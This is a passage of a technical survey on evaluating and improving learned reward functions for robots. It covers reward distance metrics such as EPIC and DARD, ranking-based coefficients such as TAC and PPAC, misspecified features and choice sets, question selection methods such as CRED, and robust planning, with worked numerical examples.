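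Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards in this maze, then trained new policies on those rewards both there and in a second maze with the wall in another position. The table shows each learned reward's distance to the true reward, measured on random movements in the first maze, and the policies' returns under the true reward. Returns closer to zero are better.

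| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.04 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.02 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

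For the four learned rewards, the EPIC distance measured in the first maze correctly predicted which would work in the second. Mirage is a reward designed to have a misleadingly small distance. It equals the true reward except near one remote place, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Random movements seldom reach that place, so the distance is tiny, but a trained policy goes straight there. When the distance was computed on a mix of random and expert movements, it rose to 0.40. The choice of movements therefore matters as much for EPIC as the choice of held-out data does for prediction error.

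They also proved that the regret of an optimal policy is at most

16K‖R‖₂ · distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward and K is large if the trained policies often make moves that are rare in the chosen transitions. The bound holds in environments that nobody has tested, but it is loose. Even with K = 1, the smallest possible value, a discount factor of 0.99 and a distance of 0.1 allow a loss of 160 times the typical reward per step. Earning that reward at every step would bring in only 100 times as much in total.

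EPIC's standard form also requires the reward of impossible moves, because it pairs states at random. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward has never seen anything like this and may return any number. Their *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance*, or DARD, uses a model of how the environment works to replace the random states with ones the robot could reach:

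C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″) ]

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ one that can follow s′. In the last term, S″ need not be reachable from S′, but the two are usually close. In simulations of navigation among several agents and of a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC. The price is that the distance depends on the environment model. Wulfe and colleagues recommend it where the physics is unlikely to change between training and use.

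Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that DARD has no proven regret bound and that EPIC does not bound worst-case regret as they define it. The distances they propose bound worst-case regret from above and below, but only for a given environment. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could provide a lower bound for every environment, because even a terrible reward causes no regret where the robot's actions have no effect.

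All these distances require the true reward for comparison. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another instead, reasoning that a large cluster of similar rewards from different methods or data is more likely to be right. This is another form of posterior disagreement and has the same weakness. If none of the training data contained lava, the learned rewards may well agree about lava and all be wrong.

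### Comparing rankings

A person who can't state a reward can still put some trajectories in order. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, or TAC, measures how well a reward function reproduces that order. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the cosine between weights. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

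where P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward order the same way, Q the number they order in opposite ways, X₀ the number tied only under the reward, and Y₀ the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 to 1.

In one example, a car has four options: driving safely (reward 10), staying parked (0), crashing (−50), and a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe drive and a 10% chance of the crash. The gamble's average reward is 4, which ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so their Kendall rank correlation is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

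In practice, people can rank only a few trajectories. On the grid with food and water that Booth and colleagues used, scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200. With 25 trajectories the correlation was 0.93, but a full ranking of 25 involves 300 pairs. The trajectories should show very different behaviour. Both trajectories in a pair should have the same start, because otherwise potential shaping can change the result. An engineer who tests several buildings can combine the pairs, as long as each pair comes from a single building.

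Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for this grid. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. This difference probably overstates the benefit, because the "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, which was also the measure of which agents were better, and because one reward was almost useless in 11 of the 12 pairs.

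A more realistic follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), had 11 practitioners set eight reward weights by hand for a simulated lunar lander, using comparisons that one of the researchers had made from video. Everyone could see the total reward of both trajectories in each pair, and six participants also saw the TAC. Agents trained on those six participants' final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was only just significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042). The second group's standard error was also 20 percentage points, which fits one participant who succeeded almost every time and four who failed, so one more success in that group would have changed the result considerably.

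The same study turned the coefficient into a training objective, Soft-TAC, by replacing the count of agreements with a smooth function:

E[ y · tanh(α(G₁ − G₂)) ]

where G₁ and G₂ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 otherwise, and α sets how sharply the function responds. An answer that strongly contradicts the reward has little influence on training, which helps if the answer is a mistake. On the lander, Soft-TAC led to 70% successful landings and the usual objective to 50%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, its fastest laps took 271 seconds on average instead of 278. Once a learner maximises agreement on some pairs, judging the result takes different pairs.

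In 2026, Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, proposed a finer ranking that asks nothing more of the user. Their *Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient*, or PPAC, starts from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories. It imitates the rejected ones to get a poor policy, estimates from the preferred ones how valuable each action is, and improves the policy in small steps:

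new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Â(s, a) / α)

Â is the estimated advantage of an action over the policy's usual choice, and α limits the size of the step. If the estimates are accurate, each policy is better than the last, so the order is known. The reward under test then ranks the same policies from the starting state of each pair, and

PPAC = average Spearman correlation between the two rankings

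Wang and colleagues compared it with TAC on a grid world with a locked door and on the simulated runner HalfCheetah. They used the true reward, an equivalent shaped version, and two versions with a bonus for an irrelevant goal.

| Reward | TAC, both tasks | PPAC, locked door | PPAC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped version | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
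| Large irrelevant bonus | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

TAC gave both flawed rewards a perfect score, but all the trajectories came from one expert and one mediocre policy, so any reward that ranked the expert higher would have scored 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using a dozen varied trajectories, which might have exposed the bonuses.

PPAC also assumes that the preferred trajectories come from an optimal policy. In ordinary pairwise questions, the preferred plan is only the better of two, and another plan may be preferred to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the order becomes unreliable with little data, and that a high score is valid only for behaviour the trajectories cover.

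### Ranking every plan or judging the one that will run

The small bonus in the table may not have changed the best policy. If it didn't, the perfect TAC score correctly reflected what the user would get, and the lower PPAC score was a false alarm. Whether the full ranking matters depends on what the reward is for.

Gleave and colleagues argue for ranking every option. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the robot has learned that C is better than B. The robot will still go to A, so testing its behaviour will not reveal the error. If A becomes unreachable, the robot will go to C, the worst option. Checking the full ranking would have revealed the error beforehand. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses TAC for practical reasons, since training policies for its tasks, which include pandemic rules and insulin doses, takes too much computation, and finding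 the best policy is infeasible.

In the example with plans A to E, ranking the training plans can reveal errors in the learned weights. The weights (0.5, 0.5) have a relative reward of 1 on the training instance, but they tie B with C, whereas the user prefers C, so the TAC is 0.82. This check isn't reliable, since a learned w₁ of 0.48 ranks all three training plans correctly and still leads to D in the test.

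The argument for judging only the chosen plan is that it is the only one that affects the user. TAC counts every pair of plans equally, while a planner uses only the top-ranked plan. Suppose a person ranks 12 plans. A reward that puts the worst plan first but orders the other 11 correctly has a TAC of 0.67, and the robot carries out the worst plan. A reward that puts the best plan first but reverses the other 11 has a TAC of −0.67, and the robot carries out the plan the person wants most. With 100 plans, putting the worst first and ordering the rest correctly would give a TAC of 0.96.

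For a robot that will repeat one task in one place, the user's opinion of the chosen plan is the better test. If the reward will also be used in other buildings or to train new policies, the ranking of the remaining plans matters too. An engineer can combine the two tests by including the robot's chosen plans for several new instances in the set that the user ranks. The engineer can then report separately how often the user ranks the robot's choice first.

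## Finding the cause and reducing the gap

Once an engineer has ruled out the planner, the scoring and the sensors, a gap between training and test reward has two likely explanations. Either the user's answers left too many weights possible, or no weights on the current features describe this user's preferences. The easiest way to find out which is to ask the user more varied questions. If there were too few answers, the gap should shrink. If the model is wrong, the gap will persist, and no single set of weights will fit the answers from different instances.

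### One more question

In the example with plans A to E, the user has compared A with B and A with C, which leaves w₁ between 1/7 and 6/7. The one remaining training question compares B with C. The user prefers C, by 0.72 to 0.44. C minus B is (−0.7, 0.7), so w₂ must be at least as large as w₁, and w₁ is at most 1/2.

| | After two answers | After "B or C?" |
|---|---|---|
| Possible values of w₁ | 1/7 to 6/7 | 1/7 to 1/2 |
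| Midpoint | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Training plan | A | A |
| Test plan | D | E |
| Relative reward in the test | 0.58 | 1 |
| Share of possible weights that lead to E | 45% | 91% |
| Guaranteed relative reward with non-negative features | 0.17 | 0.35 |

The answer to this question closes the gap without changing the training plan, so a learner that works with equivalence regions would never select the question. A learner that maximises information gain would select it, because either answer halves the range of remaining weights, and no question with two possible answers can do better.

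The repair is incomplete because weights between 7/15 and 1/2 are still possible, and they lead to D. A single answer would also be much weaker evidence if the user were noisy. Under the softmax rule with weights of this size, the user would pick C over B only 57% of the time, so the engineer would need to ask several such questions before the estimate settled.

### Answers that do not fit together

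Suppose a third instance offers a fast plan G, with a speed of 0.6 and comfort of 0.2, and a comfortable plan H, with a speed of 0.2 and comfort of 0.8. H passes meeting rooms. The user dislikes noise there and would give up 0.5 of reward to avoid it, but the robot has no feature for noise. G is worth 0.32 to the user and H only 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12, so the user picks G.

With speed and comfort as the only features, this answer requires 0.4w₁ ≥ 0.6w₂, or w₁ ≥ 0.6. The answer about B and C required w₁ ≤ 0.5, so no weights satisfy both. More answers cannot help, because the robot picks E only if w₁ is below 7/15 and G only if w₁ is above 0.6. It has to fail on at least one of the two instances.

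The engineer could not see this from either instance alone. Any w₁ from 1/7 to 1/2 reproduces all three answers about A, B and C, and any w₁ from 0.6 upwards reproduces the answer about G and H. The engineer should therefore fit each instance separately and check whether the ranges overlap. Comparing two point estimates is not enough, because they can also be far apart when there are few answers.

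One contradiction may be a mistake by the user. But if the user errs on 15% of questions, five independent answers would all contradict the earlier weights by mistake only about once in 13,000 cases. Asking the same question five times doesn't give independent answers, because people remember what they said. The user may also want a different trade-off in the new building, in which case the missing feature is whatever makes that building different.

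Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, let the robot estimate how well its own model explains a person. Their example is a robot arm carrying a cup. The person keeps pushing the arm closer to the table, but the robot has no feature for distance to the table. The robot assumes that the probability of an input falls with its cost C under the weights w:

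P(input | w, β) ∝ exp(−β C(input, w))

Most learners fix β in advance. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person approaches perfect consistency with w. Bobu and colleagues instead infer β together with the weights. If some weights explain the pushes well, β is high for those weights. If none do, β is low for all of them, and the robot can discount the pushes instead of learning the wrong weights from them.

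They acknowledge that the robot can still mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when it has many features with which to explain a push. Only a lot more input helps then, because some weights may fit each push, but eventually no weights will fit them all. A low β can also result from either a missing feature or a careless user. Fitting β separately for each building could help tell them apart. A careless user should produce a low β in each building, while a missing feature that matters only between buildings should produce a high β in each one and a low β when the engineer pools the answers.

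### A wrong account of the user's options

Even with the right features, a robot can infer the wrong preferences if it misjudges which options the person was choosing among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack on the shelf that has more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

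The mistake enters through the denominator of the choice rule:

P(choice c | w, C) = exp(β R(c, w)) / Σ exp(β R(c′, w)), summed over every c′ in C

where C is the set of available options. The shopper saw one pack, so the true sum has one term and the probability is 1 whatever the weights are. The purchase contains no information about preferences. The robot puts two packs in the sum and learns something false. In a shop where both packs are easy to see, the same person would presumably buy the cheap one, and the two purchases would demand opposite weights on price.

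In one experiment, a simulated person demonstrates a route through a grid that contains lava, considering only routes that end at the goal. The robot assumes that the person also considered and rejected a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. The person's best demonstration is long and crosses lava, so the robot learns a badly wrong reward. This robot earns 0.666 less than one that knows which routes the person considered.

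Such errors are often harmless. Freedman and colleagues also drew random option sets for the person and the robot, with 24 cases for each of five kinds of mismatch. The median loss was zero for every kind. The largest losses came when each set contained options that the other lacked and only the robot's set contained the best option. Pairwise questions leave less room for this error than demonstrations because the robot picks the two options, though a user can still overlook part of a plan.

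Adding the missing feature or the true set of options corrects a wrong model. Methods for choosing better questions address only a lack of information. Tung and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the robot knows the features and that the true reward carries over to new environments.

### Choosing questions for use elsewhere

An engineer who knows roughly where the robot will work can choose questions for that setting. The generalised acquisition function of Ellis and colleagues does this with a measure f of how well two reward functions agree. For each possible question Q, it computes how well two random samples from the posterior would agree, on average, after the user answered:

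score(Q) = Σ P(q | Q) · E[ f(w, w′) | Q, q ], summed over the possible answers q

The formula doesn't include the true weights, because it uses each posterior sample in turn in their place. The designer computes f for the new setting, but the questions come from the setting where they are easy to ask.

In the worked example, let f be 1 if two weight vectors lead to the same test plan and 0 if they don't. After two answers, two random samples agree half of the time. With an error-free user, the candidate questions score as follows:

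| Question | Expected agreement on the test plan | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A or C, again | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| B or C | 0.92 | 1 bit |
| D or E | 1 | 0.99 bits |

"B or C?" has a slightly higher information gain because its answer gives the learner more information about the weights, but "D or E?" has a higher agreement score because its answer determines what the robot will do.

Ellis and colleagues compared their method with information gain in three transfer tests with simulated users. In the first, trajectories had 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the target setting. In the second, the system asked about feeding a patient with one model of robot arm, then applied the learned reward to another model. In the third, the system learned writing preferences from comments on a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and applied them to a philosophy forum. In all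 three tests, their method agreed better with the true reward in the target setting than information gain did, by up to 85%.

These scores all measure how well reward functions agree, for example on how to rank trajectories. They don't measure the reward a plan earns in the new setting, so the tests don't show how much of a train-test gap the method would close.

### Imagining new environments

If the training instance offers only uninformative plans, choosing carefully among them won't help much. CRED, short for counterfactual reasoning and environment design, changes the instance as well. In the 2025 version by Tung and colleagues, the robot prepares each question as follows:

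1. Propose an environment, for example by turning a stretch of grass into gravel.
2. Draw many weight vectors from the posterior and keep a few that point in very different directions.
3. For each of these, work out how the robot would behave in the proposed environment if those were the user's weights.
4. Compute the information gain of every pair of resulting routes and keep the best pair.
5. Use the result to propose a more promising environment, and repeat.
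6. Show the user the best pair found in any environment.

Bayesian optimisation proposes the environments. A 15-by-15 grid has 225 cells, too many to search directly, so a neural network first compresses each layout into a shorter list of numbers. For the street networks, the search works directly with the distance, travel time and change in height of each of 12 streets, 36 numbers in total.

The experiment had ten simulated users. One baseline picked the most informative pair from randomly generated routes. Another followed the robot's current best guess but made a quarter of its moves at random. The other two each used only half of CRED. The table shows the average reward lost on test maps.

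| How the robot chose its questions | Test grids | Test streets |
|---|---|---|
| Random routes | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Best guess with random moves | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Best guess, in designed environments | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Contrasting weights, in the training environment | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED | 0.70% | 0.01% |

CRED had the smallest loss on both kinds of map, but the improvement was statistically significant only on the grids. It converged within 15 questions, while random routes needed about 25 and did not always converge.

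Neither half of CRED alone did better than random routes. Tung and colleagues attribute the random routes' strong performance to the fact that they didn't have to reach the goal, so they covered a wider range of feature values. This fits the theorem of Larian and colleagues, in which transfer depends on the directions that the feature differences span. Designing the environment helps little if the robot shows two similar routes through it.

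In the 2026 follow-up by Tung and colleagues, 25 people answered six questions per method about a robot arm over a cluttered table and six about a delivery robot. The experimenters told them what to prefer, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. On the table task, the median correlation between learned and true reward was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random routes in random environments and 0.51 for the best-guess method. On the navigation task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, in the same order. CRED's lead over random routes on the table task was not significant. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer. The study did not measure how much reward the participants' robots would have lost on new instances.

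### Teaching in several environments

The machine teaching method of Larian and colleagues selects environments from a list, whereas CRED generates new ones. It assumes a teacher who knows the true weights and wants to convey them with as little feedback as possible. The method first lists every distinct constraint on the weights that feedback in any training environment could produce. It then repeatedly adds the environment that contributes the most uncovered constraints, until every constraint is covered. Finally, it picks pieces of feedback within those environments in the same greedy way.

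This method produced the zero regret on held-out grid worlds. It also had almost no regret on a second set of grids, which contained lava. A baseline that drew the same amount of feedback at random across environments had some regret on that second set.

When teaching with comparisons, the random method used slightly more grid worlds than the greedy method, averaging 7.2 compared with 6.3, yet it covered only a small fraction of the constraints. Adding environments is therefore not enough if the comparisons made in them are uninformative. In the lava grids, for example, two random routes seldom differed in how much lava they touched, so comparing them revealed little about the most important weight.

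A robot that questions a real user has no teacher who knows the true weights w*, but this may matter less than it seems when the user compares plans. The robot can compute the feature difference between two plans before asking, and the user's answer only decides which side of the resulting boundary in weight space to keep. An engineer could therefore select environments by the directions these feature differences cover, without knowing w*. However, Larian and colleagues assume error-free feedback, and they list noisy human feedback and continuous environments as open problems.

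### Planning with the weights that remain

Sometimes no more answers are available, and the engineer has to choose among all the weights that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever has the smallest loss in the worst case:

choice = argmin over x of [ max over r of loss(r, x) ]

where r runs over every reward that fits the feedback. For planning in a new environment, x is a policy and the loss is its regret there. The size of this worst-case loss is useful in itself, because a large value means that the feedback is not informative enough for the intended use.

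Their algorithm solves a narrower problem: estimating how much more one given policy is worth than another. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value over all rewards that fit the feedback and returns the midpoint. In their one experiment, a simulated person named Alice has preferences over objects on a three-lane road, and the learner has six pieces of feedback. The differences that fit run from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returns 0.20, with a largest possible error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits could give an error as large as 1.64. The true difference is 0.39. Because the range includes both positive and negative values, the feedback doesn't determine which policy Alice prefers.

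In 2022, Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggested a related repair as future work but did not test it. Since many weights give the same training reward, an engineer could adjust the estimate after learning to maximise the worst-case reward on test instances without changing its training reward. Lazzati and Metelli's experiment doesn't test this either, because their algorithm scores two given policies and never plans in a new instance.

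Choosing cautiously can limit the damage from missing information, but it can't replace that information. In the worked example, every weight that remains after two answers keeps plan A in training, but the cautious choice in the test is D, the wrong plan for this user. After the user answers "B or C?", the largest possible loss is 0.49 for D but only 0.05 for E, so the same rule picks E.

If the test instance is unknown but its features are non-negative, the lower limit m/M on relative reward can be used to carry out the proposal. With two positive weights and ρ = w₁/w₂, m/M is the smaller of ρ*/ρ̂ and ρ̂/ρ*. After three answers, ρ* lies between 1/6 and 1. The guaranteed share of reward is highest when ρ̂ is the geometric mean of these limits, √(1/6) ≈ 0.41, or w₁ ≈ 0.29. This estimate keeps plan A and guarantees 41% of the achievable reward on any instance with non-negative features, compared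 with 35% for the midpoint.

### Rewards that a designer writes by hand

For many robots, an engineer adjusts the weights until the robot behaves well in a set of training environments. A change that fixes the robot's behavior in one environment often makes it worse in another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and then combine these rewards.

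Averaging the weights would be a mistake. Suppose a designer sets w₁ to 0.8 for the instance with plans A, B and C, and to 0.2 for the one with D and E. Both values give the right plan where the designer chose them, but their average, 0.5, leads to D. The method of Ratner and colleagues treats each hand-written reward as evidence about behaviour. It assumes that a designer with true weights w tends to pick a reward w̃ᵢ whose plan in environment i is good under w:

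P(w̃ᵢ | w) ∝ exp(β R(plan for w̃ᵢ in environment i, w))

Multiplying these probabilities over all environments gives a posterior, and the robot plans with the posterior's mean. If the designer makes no mistakes, this amounts to finding where the equivalence regions overlap. In the example, they overlap from 1/7 to 7/15, and the midpoint, 0.30, gives the right plan on both instances.

Thirty people tested the method on grid worlds, and 60 tested it on a simulated robot arm near a person and a vase. On average, designing rewards for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time than designing a single reward for all environments at once, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in held-out environments.

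The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types, and it disappeared when each contained two or all five. The method saved time with five environments, but not significantly with three, seven or nine. Regret was still lower in those cases.

In follow-up experiments, participants finished faster in environments with large equivalence regions, where many rewards produced the desired path, but the rewards they designed had higher regret elsewhere. Participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, so the studies don't show how the method works for designers who have to decide what they want.

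### What the repairs cost

Methods that use hypothetical weight vectors have to plan with each one. If CRED tried 20 environments and ten weight vectors for each question, it would solve 200 planning problems before the user saw anything. That is quick for routes on a small map, but with reinforcement learning each problem is a separate training run. Tung and colleagues suggest running them in parallel or training one policy that adapts quickly to new weights. Ellis and colleagues' method needs less computation when stored trajectories are available, because it only has to compare rewards on them.

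Imagined scenes may also be unrealistic. CRED searches for informative environments, but its objective doesn't favour realistic ones, and neither study measured realism. A simulated user has the same weights in any scene, but a person may answer differently about gravel in a drawing than about gravel outside the front door. The search can also vary only what its designer made adjustable, so it would not find the noise near the meeting rooms.

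Once a repair draws on a test instance, that instance can no longer test how well the learned weights work on others. If the user has answered "D or E?", a perfect score on that instance is no evidence about other instances. Choosing between estimates by their test scores has a similar effect, even if the user answers no questions. Suppose an engineer has ten estimates, each of which independently fails on a fifth of all instances. There is a 98% chance that at least one passes all five tuning instances, but that estimate would still fail on a fifth of the robot's later jobs.
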